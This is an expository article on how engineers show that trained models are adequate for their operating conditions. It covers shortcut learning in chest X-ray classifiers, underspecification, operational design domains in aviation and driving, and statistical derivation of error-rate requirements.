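# Characterising and explaining machine-learning models to show they are adequate for their operating conditions

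## What it takes for a model to be adequate for its operating conditions

Machine learning makes software from examples. To build a program that finds pneumonia in chest X-rays, engineers collect many thousands of X-rays with diagnoses attached, rather than writing rules for what pneumonia looks like. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers in a very general formula until its outputs agree with most of the diagnoses. The adjusted formula is a trained model. Hospitals and carmakers use such models, and aircraft engineers are working out how to use them. In all of these fields, somebody has to show that a model is good enough for its job before it is used.

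Reviewers of ordinary software can do part of this by checking the code against a specification, but a trained model has little they can read in this way. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) has 6,963,081 parameters (adjustable numbers), and no engineer chose any of them to represent a sign of disease. The case for such a model has to rest mostly on its behaviour, which depends on the conditions in which it is observed.

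### What a test score covers

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats a trained model as a function $f: X \to Y$ from a space of inputs (here, X-ray images) to a space of outputs (diagnoses). If $g$ is the true relation between inputs and outputs, which is usually unknown, then a perfect model has $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$. Nobody can check this for every input because there are too many. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, and with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images of that size has about 120,000 digits.

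Engineers therefore work from a sample of labelled data, which they split into three sets. The algorithm sets the model's parameters from the training set. Engineers use a smaller tuning set to choose settings such as when to stop training, and they keep the test set out of model building entirely. Zech and colleagues divided the patients of two hospital systems 70:10:20 and kept each patient's images in one set, so that the network could not score well by recognising a patient.

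The test score is an estimate of the generalisation error, the expected error on new inputs from a stated distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

In the simplest case, the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good test score as an assurance about average performance on future data from $P$. That assurance no longer holds when the inputs in use follow some other distribution $Q$, which engineers call distribution shift. A larger test set from the same source makes the estimate of $R_P$ more precise but provides no more information about $R_Q$.

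### Adequacy as a relation

It follows that nobody can call a model adequate without saying where and for what. Adequacy is a relation between a model, a domain and a requirement: in that domain, the model meets that requirement. (Engineers call the written specification of the domain the operational design domain, or ODD.)

A recent experiment shows how much both of the other terms matter. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and then tested it on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The network scores each image for several findings and flags a finding when its score passes a threshold tuned on NIH data. It flagged 42.4% of the true cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH, but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one case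 out of 121. If the requirement were to flag at least a third of edema cases, which is a low bar for a hospital, the model would be adequate at NIH but not at Stanford.

Suppose instead that the model only has to sort the day's X-rays so that a radiologist reads the likeliest edema cases first. Sorting is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random sorting gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. At Stanford the same network still had an AUC above 0.82 for edema, because the scores had fallen below the threshold almost all together and had largely kept their order.

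A model can also perform better in a new domain. On ten comparable findings, the network's average AUC rose from 0.829 on the NIH images to 0.893 on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may explain the rise, since a panel of radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. An apparent change in a model's performance can partly reflect a change in label quality.

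### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

Safety requirements often set a maximum failure probability, but it is not obvious that a trained model can have a failure probability. A brake wears out at some rate, whereas a program does the same thing every time and either contains a bug or doesn't. Aviation guidelines therefore set no failure probabilities for software and require a rigorous development process instead. A trained model that no longer learns in use is just as deterministic, so if it misreads an image today, it will misread the identical image next year.

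Pai assigns it a failure probability all the same, because the inputs arrive at random. Let $\Pr(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ turns up in use, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ be 1 if the model's answer to $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Training permanently fixes the first factor. All the randomness comes from the second, which describes the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of condition occurs in use.

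Take a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while they taxi, which is Pai's own example, and give it some invented figures. The model gets 2% of daytime images wrong and 20% of night-time images. At an airport where 90% of the images come from daytime, the failure probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 3.8%. At an airport with as much night traffic as day traffic it is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 11%. If the requirement is 5%, the model is adequate at the first airport and inadequate at the second, though nobody has touched it. (Even this assumes that night looks the same at both airports. If the second has different lighting, the figure of 20% may not hold there.)

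The result is a long-run average, and the failures are not evenly spread. If the model fails to detect a sign in evening light, it is likely to miss that sign for one aircraft after another while the light stays the same.

### The pneumonia study and shortcuts

In 2018 there was still little evidence that moving between hospitals matters this much, and Zech and colleagues set out to measure the effect. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The team trained the same type of network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together, and computed the AUC for pneumonia on held-out images.

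| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on a single hospital did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. More surprisingly, the network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored higher on the pooled test images (0.931) than on the images from either hospital alone (0.733 and 0.805).

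Pooling the Mount Sinai and NIH images creates pairs that neither set contains alone, in which a Mount Sinai patient has pneumonia and an NIH patient does not. By a rough count from the study's figures, nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten of the other images came from NIH, so these make up nearly three quarters of all pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right. Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for that rule.

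The rule works only if a network can tell from an image which hospital it came from. A network trained to do this was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions into which the researchers divided an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell images from inpatient wards and the emergency department apart without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of files had its colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

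None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as evidence, so they ran an experiment to test it. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and 5% of them had pneumonia. Only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on pooled test images from the two hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

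The Indiana figures are somewhat uncertain, since only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Of the three networks, the one trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score, so pooling the data probably did no harm in itself. The harm would come from using 0.931 to predict how well the network would perform at a new hospital.

A feature like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but not in all the conditions of use, is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gathered cases from across the field under that name. Testing at other hospitals does not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network can score well at detecting collapsed lungs by finding drains, and it will keep scoring well at other hospitals where doctors insert them. Zech and colleagues point out that such a network might miss a patient who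 has just arrived at the emergency department and has no drain yet.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained on data that favour a shortcut often do not all have the same defect. Even networks that come out of an identical process with the same test score can differ widely once the conditions change. The researchers call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with about equally low error on the training distribution. Engineers cannot distinguish these models by their test scores, so which one they get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines the starting values of the parameters.

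Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ equally well. Under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 48% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second.

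The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The size of the effect depends on the test. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the spread was only about twice that on ordinary photographs. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. For two of the copies, the stated probabilities fitted the outcomes almost equally well on each of the four familiar camera types,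 but one copy's fitted better than the other's on the new type.

Tests under changed conditions provide evidence of adequacy only for the parameters tested, so a team that retrains its model using the same procedure and data cannot assume that the evidence applies to the new model.

### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

Both studies are old by the standards of the field, but larger models with more varied training data still show similar weaknesses in pathology. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 large networks that developers had trained on tissue images for others to adapt to particular diagnoses. All 20 were sensitive to differences between medical centres that have nothing to do with disease. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the hospital of origin could be predicted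 from the networks' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a malignant patch of tissue as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. Corrections after training reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

A network can encode which hospital an image came from without failing, since it may encode the disease more strongly. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) compares the two signals by measuring whether each image, in the network's internal features, is closer to images of the same tissue type from other hospitals or to images of a different tissue type from its own hospital. On one set of tumour and normal tissue, the hospital signal was at least as strong as the tissue signal for 9% of the images in the best of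 20 networks and for 99% in the worst. The networks in which the tissue signal dominated also lost less accuracy when the researchers made hospital correlate with diagnosis in the training data.

Underspecification also persists. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected published figures on medical imaging models retrained with different seeds. The standard deviations were between 0.002 and 0.024 on scores that run from 0 to 1. The figures come from small datasets, and the researchers expect the effect to shrink on larger ones. In their simulations, a seed effect of 0.01 was enough to make a one-point lead of one method over another untrustworthy, however large the test set. Seeds also affect language models. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*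 (2025), a small model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same additional training, depending on the seed.

### Characterising and explaining

Characterising and explaining a model are two ways to learn more about it than its test score shows. Characterising it means establishing what it does under different conditions, such as how often it errs at each hospital, by day and by night, and with each type of camera. Explaining it means establishing why it behaves that way, for instance that it responds to a metal token in the corner of the image.

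Only characterisation produces the number that a requirement specifies. If the test conditions match the conditions of use, it can support a claim of adequacy even when nobody understands how the model works. However, it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to sample. Zech and colleagues, for example, did not think of inverted colours until they saw them.

An explanation could reveal problems at a new site before anyone collects images there. For example, anyone who knows that a network relies on the token can predict trouble at a hospital that uses no tokens. But the explanation has to be true of the model and relevant to the decision at hand. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, could warn of wrong outputs. They measured how much each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error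 detector based on the model's own confidence, calibrated at the training hospital. Their results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUC at any of the sites.

An explanation also gives no error rate, so its main use in showing that a model is adequate is probably to direct testing. If a network seems to detect collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, the next step is to collect X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains and count how many it misses.

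## How the operating conditions are described

The operational design domain (ODD) originated in driving automation, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). The engineering body SAE International defines the ODD, in its standard J3016, as the conditions that engineers specifically designed a driving system for, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. For example, a carmaker might promise that its system will drive on motorways, in daylight and below 100 km/h, because it cannot promise that the system will drive anywhere at any time.

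Two later standards, the British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020) and the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 34503 (2023), provide a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces part of the ISO list, in which one branch covers scenery, such as junctions and lanes, and another covers environmental conditions, such as wind, rain and fog. If engineers use this vocabulary to write their ODD in a machine-readable format, a program can check whether a test scenario stays within the ODD and generate new scenarios that do.

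Engineers must also decide how to treat conditions they leave off the list. A restrictive ODD includes only what it lists, while a permissive ODD includes everything it does not explicitly exclude. If nobody thought of wildfire smoke, it falls outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one. The restrictive form suits trained models better, since nobody has evidence of how the model behaves in smoke.

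### The system and its ML component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took the term ODD from the car industry but applies it only to the ML component, which is the trained model together with the processing before and after it. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) uses a separate term, operational domain (OD), for the conditions in which the whole system has to work. Aviation engineers already record the operating conditions of their systems, but EASA considers these records too coarse to guide the collection of training data.

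One of EASA's examples is a landing aid from Daedalean. It guides the pilots of light aircraft onto hard-surfaced runways by day and in good visibility, with a forward-looking camera as its only external sensor. The OD includes altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation from the approach path, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. A pilot could check all of these without knowing that the system contains a neural network. But the network receives a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, so the ODD also includes the image's brightness and contrast. EASA suggests blur from a vibrating camera as another image parameter. Brightness, contrast and blur can all differ between two approaches at the same altitude and time of day and in the same weather.

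The ranges can also differ. If the model doesn't meet its performance requirements in the worst weather, engineers can give the ODD stricter weather limits than the OD. They then have to keep the excluded inputs away from the model, for instance by switching off the guidance and leaving the landing to the pilot. In exceptional cases, they make a range wider in the ODD than in the OD to improve the model's performance on that parameter.

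EASA asks developers to trace the parameters of the ODD back to those of the OD where they correspond. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found only limited guidance on how to get from one to the other, which leaves this step largely up to developers. EASA is also still revising its concept paper, and invited comments on a proposed third issue until August (EASA, 2026).

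### Parameters, ranges and the relations between them

An ODD consists of a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their permitted ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. In one example from Christensen and colleagues, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, so separate ranges for speed and turning radius do not describe what the car can do.

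Here is a small invented ODD for a camera that detects runways:

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway, $d$ | 0.5 to 5 km |
| Visibility, $v$ | 5 to 10 km |
| Angle of descent | 2.5° to 3.5° |
| Height of the sun above the horizon | 10° to 70° |
| Rainfall | 0 to 2 mm per hour |

We add one dependency to this taxonomy, which requires visibility to be at least twice the distance to the runway ($v \geq 2d$). An aircraft 4 km from the runway in 6 km visibility is within both ranges but outside the ODD, because the rule requires 8 km visibility. If visibility stays the same, the aircraft enters the ODD at 3 km. On a plot of distance against visibility, the two ranges form a rectangle, and the rule excludes one corner that makes up 28% of the area. A team that tested the whole rectangle would spend over a quarter of its effort on conditions the system is not meant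 for. Omitting the rule from the ODD would overstate the conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

In general, if $X$ is the region that the ranges define and $R_1, \dots, R_r$ are the rules, the ODD is the set of points in $X$ that satisfy every rule:

$$\text{ODD} = \{x \in X : R_1(x), \dots, R_r(x) \text{ all hold}\}$$

This set does not specify how often each condition occurs, although the failure probability depends on that frequency, as with the sign detector at the two airports. EASA's definition of the ODD therefore includes each parameter's distribution as well as its range.

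These frequencies are laborious to write down because they depend on one another. Suppose it rains in 10% of flying hours and is foggy in 5%. Rain and fog could then coincide in anything from 0% to 5% of hours, so engineers would also need to specify how often they do. With dozens of parameters, a full table of such figures becomes unmanageable. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes that engineers specify only the frequencies of each parameter on its own and a function for each dependency they know about, such as that between season and temperature. An algorithm then constructs a joint distribution that fits both. This saves a great deal of work, but the algorithm cannot supply dependencies the engineers missed.

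### Kinds of data inside and outside the ODD

Road engineers mostly develop operational design domains (ODDs) from driving scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from the data that a model can encounter in use, and groups the parameters along three dimensions. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature or image brightness, describe conditions outside the aircraft or other product. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, describe the product's own state. System health parameters specify whether the system must keep working with faults such as a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

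The main example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. Speed is given as a Mach number, its ratio to the speed of sound. An ML component that works only during take-off has an operational design domain (ODD) from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train on, so the model within the component has a smaller ODD that begins at sea level. If heavy cargo aircraft turn out to reach Mach 0.5 during take-off once the system is in service, the engineers missed a requirement.

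Kaakai and colleagues then sort data by their position relative to the ODD. The examples below apply to the model:

| Category | Position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside, away from the limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the model must handle | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
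| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside | A cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5 |
| Inlier | Outside in reality, but inside after a data error | 20,000 feet, scaled by mistake to 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

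A point's category depends on which ODD it is judged against. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose ODD extends below sea level. EASA instead uses "edge case" for a value that occurs rarely.

The categories are useful because engineers have to treat them differently. They must show that the model behaves correctly on edge cases and feasible corner cases, and they must keep outliers from reaching it. They can catch some inliers by comparing two independent measurements. If outliers keep turning up in service, as with the cargo aircraft, engineers may have to redraw the ODD.

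Novelties are the hardest to deal with. In the example, the ODD omits air temperature. The Mach number for a given airspeed falls as the air gets warmer, so the model can receive a misleading value and respond to Mach 0.3 as if it were Mach 0.225. Both values are in range, so a check of the listed parameters finds nothing wrong. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if engineers could detect such data in use, they would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD. Sometimes an impossible output reveals the problem, but otherwise engineers can prevent it only by finding the missing parameter during development. Restricting the ODD does not help, because the missing parameter would still go unchecked.

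The colour-inverted X-rays from Mount Sinai would probably have been novelties too. A hospital might well specify the patient's age and the X-ray angle, and the inverted images could have met both conditions.

### Building an ODD from data

Experts can often name the parameters and give their ranges, but the relations between them may depend on something as complex as the weather. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the ODD from recorded data. Each record is a point whose coordinates are parameter values, such as altitude and speed. They first merge near-identical records so that frequently recorded conditions do not count for more. The remaining records from inside the domain become anchor points.

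Around each anchor point $x_i$ they place a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ determines how far the kernel extends in each direction, and the method sets it from the distance to the nearest other anchor. Where anchors are close together, the kernels are wide enough to bridge the gaps. An isolated anchor gets a narrow kernel, so a single unusual record brings little territory into the ODD. The affinity of a new point $x$ combines all $N$ kernels:

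$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-\alpha_i(x))$$

If a point has an affinity of 0.6 to one anchor and 0.5 to another, and the other anchors are too far away to matter, its combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The point belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity is at least a threshold $\zeta$. With a threshold of 0.7, this point belongs to the ODD, although its affinity to either anchor alone would be too low.

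Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using inside records that they did not use as anchors. They choose the share of inside records they are willing to exclude by mistake, say 10%, and conformal calibration finds a threshold that excludes no more than that share, provided that future records come from the same source.

If some records come from conditions known to be outside the domain, engineers set a maximum affinity for them, which must be lower than the threshold. The algorithm finds the outside record whose affinity exceeds this maximum by the most, picks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, shrinks the kernel by a fixed factor, and repeats.

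Suppose that the point with affinity 0.8 is such a record and the maximum allowed is 0.1. Halving the entries of a kernel's matrix squares its value at every point, so the first step reduces 0.6 to 0.36 and the combined affinity to 0.68. The kernel with value 0.5 is now the larger, and shrinking it to 0.25 reduces the combined affinity to 0.52. Three more steps reduce it to 0.35, 0.18 and 0.08, and the algorithm stops. Both anchors remain in the ODD because a kernel always equals 1 at its own centre, but the area between them has shrunk, which can exclude some valid conditions. In 72 test configurations, at most 5.0% of the separately sampled valid points that had passed the threshold failed it afterwards.

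### How the kernel method compares with simpler shapes

The simplest operational design domain (ODD) is a box with a range for each parameter, which cannot express dependencies between parameters. A polytope, a region with flat sides, can express linear rules such as $v \geq 2d$ but not curved ones. Engineers can also use the convex hull of their data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. If the data form two separate clusters, the hull includes the empty space between them.

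Christensen and colleagues compared estimated regions with the true ones on artificial domains with known boundaries, using 1,000 anchors. They divided the area that the two regions share by the area that at least one of them covers, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. The kernel method scored 0.855 on two separate discs and 0.775 on a banana-shaped region, while the convex hull scored 0.488 and 0.338. On a ring, the hull scored slightly higher, with 0.898 against 0.892, but its mistakes lay deeper inside the excluded hole, while the kernel method's mistakes formed a thin layer along the boundary.

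On each two-dimensional shape, several established statistical methods for estimating where data lie were slightly better than the kernel method at ranking inside points above outside ones, though never by more than about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers instead recommend the kernel method for properties that matter to a certifying authority. The same records always produce the same ODD, in whatever order they arrive, and with suitable normalisation the units make no difference.

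The method did worse in a test with five parameters, accepting 86% of the points outside the domain at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Small affinities add up under the formula, so a hundred anchors that each contribute 0.01 give a total of 0.63. The useful thresholds in this case are very close to 1, so the method depends heavily on calibration. In a separate set of tests that included the same domain, calibrated thresholds excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

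The researchers also applied the method to ACAS X, a new generation of systems that warn pilots of collisions with other aircraft. They used 622,110 anchors for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Experts had already defined each part's domain, so the researchers could check the result against a million sampled points. Over 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the domain. However, at the calibrated threshold it accepted only 59% of the inside points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domains.

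In another experiment, the researchers removed all records in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of held-out points from this region, and the kernel method included 4.2%. When the researchers supplied other points from the region as known examples outside the operating conditions, the kernel method's figure fell to 0.55%. The kernel method can therefore learn to exclude a region from examples, but this offers no protection against a dangerous region that nobody has recorded.

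### Named conditions and raw inputs

In collision avoidance, the ODD and the model use the same quantities. For example, the vertical separation of two aircraft is both a parameter of the ODD and an input to the model. By contrast, the camera image in Daedalean's system consists of 786,432 numbers (three colour values for each pixel), none of which is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. Light rain might appear as drops on the lens, a shine on the runway, a slight loss of contrast or not at all, and the same grey blur could come from fog or a dirty lens.

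Engineers can translate some conditions into properties of the image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach by Cappi and colleagues that does this for landing by projecting the aircraft's position into the geometry of the image. For example, if a camera has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels (an invented figure), a runway 45 metres wide appears 1,000 × 45 / 3,000 = 15 pixels wide from 3 km away and 9 pixels wide from 5 km. Engineers can therefore convert a limit on distance into a limit on apparent size and check it in every image of a dataset. No such formula exists for light rain. Cappi and colleagues supplement the geometry with features that people use to find a runway by eye, and EASA accepts that some parameters must be defined in words, which experts then have to review.

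Dario and colleagues observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. If engineers could define in pixels what a runway looks like in every permitted condition, they could write an ordinary program to find it. It may therefore seem inconsistent to base the safety case for a learned model on a specification of the domain.

An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions under which developers claim that a model is adequate. It does not have to describe every input within those limits. For example, an airport can measure visibility and the time of day without defining a runway in pixels, and the developers make no claim about the model when visibility is below the permitted range. Even an incomplete ODD therefore excludes many conditions for which there is no evidence.

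Parameter ranges seem right for setting the outer limits of the operational design domain (ODD), but they leave a good deal open inside those limits. With a conventional formula for, say, braking distance, engineers who know the speed and the road surface know all the inputs. With a camera, two approaches with identical values for every parameter can produce very different images, and the model may fail on only one of them. Evidence that the model works inside the ODD therefore has to come from a sample of real or realistic images, and the claim extends only to images produced in the same way, by a similar camera in a similar position. A new lens could invalidate the claim even if every parameter stayed in range.

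Fitting the ODD to data avoids some of the difficulty of specifying it, but leaves the ODD with the same gaps as the data. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD will include dangerous conditions that occur in the records and exclude valid ones that don't. Calibration does not correct this. For ACAS X, they set the threshold to exclude about 10% of valid records, yet the method rejected 41% of valid points for the vertical part. The 10% applies when conditions occur as often as they did in the recordings, but the test points also included conditions the recordings had missed.

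If engineers draw the ODD around the data they already have, the data will cover it almost by definition, so good coverage will not show that they collected enough. EASA's separate OD helps avoid this problem because it comes from the job the system has to do. Engineers can compare the fitted ODD with the OD and list the conditions that the job requires but the data lack. For each missing condition, they can collect more data, prevent the model from being used in it or restrict the job.

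## Required error rates and how they are measured

An ODD specifies where a model has to work, but not how often it may be wrong there. Aviation engineers derive the acceptable error rate from the harm a failure could do, working backwards from the aircraft to the model. Pai does this for the camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while they taxi.

### From a safety target to an error rate per image

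Pilots watch for No Entry signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance permits once in 1,000 flight hours. The warning can fail for several reasons, including hardware faults. Engineers divide the permitted failure rate among these causes with a fault tree, a diagram of a failure's possible causes. The share for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs, so the system may miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

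However, the network processes one image at a time, and the system has time to take several. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 15.4 metres a second. If the sign comes into range at 85 metres, a rough calculation from Pai's figures leaves just over a second for detection, after allowing for the pilot's 3-second reaction time and maximum braking. In that time the system takes 12 images. It warns the pilot if the network detects the sign in at least 6 of them, so the warning fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

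Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent of one another, their number follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(\text{no warning}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Here $p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$ is the probability of one particular pattern of $i$ misses, and the binomial coefficient counts the patterns. With $p = 0.1$, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The remaining terms bring the total to 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the permitted rate. The total reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves some margin.

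A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten therefore seems good enough for a system that may miss one sign in 5,000. If a single detection were enough to trigger the warning, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and the system would still meet its requirement. But if the network also detects a sign in 1% of images that contain none, a threshold of one detection would cause false alarms in 11% of 12-image sequences without a sign. With a threshold of six, fewer than one in a billion would cause a false alarm. Pai derives only the limit on missed signs and acknowledges that ignoring false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

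### When the images fail together

Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network gets all 12 right or all 12 wrong, and the extra images don't help. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then produces a failure rate of 0.1 for the system, which is 500 times the target.

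Much weaker dependence also invalidates the calculation. Suppose the network misses the sign in every image on 1% of approaches and, on the rest, misses it in each image independently with probability 9%. Its overall miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the requirement, but the system fails on at least 1% of approaches, which is 50 times the target. To meet the target, the network must fail throughout on fewer than 2 in 10,000 approaches, whatever its average miss rate over all images.

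Pai accepts that the images are not independent but gives two reasons for assuming that they are. First, a deterministic network can at best be right every time and at worst wrong every time. Random failure lies between these extremes, so Pai treats a requirement derived from it as a tolerable worst case. Second, the binomial formula serves only to set the requirement. Engineers must verify the component on realistic sequences, in which the images do depend on one another.

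The argument about extremes doesn't seem to work, because a network whose misses cluster can do much worse than a randomly failing network with the same average. The argument about verification is better. Pai also keeps the requirement for the component as a whole, which is to miss a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Engineers can test that on complete approaches without assuming anything about how the images within an approach are related. The 0.1 figure is then useful as a training goal, but the safety case has to rest on the test of complete approaches.

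### How many images a test needs

A test on $n$ independent images gives an observed miss rate $\hat{R}$ that differs from the true rate $R$ by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the difference exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\Pr(|R - \hat{R}| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Pai chooses a tolerance of 0.012, which is half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. Solving for $n$ gives $\ln(2/0.001) / (2 \times 0.012^2)$, or 26,393 images. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images needed.

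Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true miss rate is, so its interval has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where results vary most by chance. Results vary less at rates near 10%, and an exact binomial interval is narrower there because it accounts for this. Its upper end is the miss rate that would give a 2.5% chance of this few misses or fewer, and its lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of this many or more. If a network misses the sign in 100 of 1,000 images, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 8.2% to 12.0%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 5.7% to 14.3%. With a limit of 12.4%, the network would therefore pass if judged by the exact interval but not if judged by Hoeffding's.

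Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as another way to reduce the sample size. With the same tolerance and risk, it requires about 6,800 images instead of 26,393.

These figures count independent images. If the model succeeds or fails on all 12 images from one approach together, they provide little more information than one image. Engineers who need 26,393 independent samples may therefore have to record nearly that many approaches, although 2,200 approaches would produce enough images.

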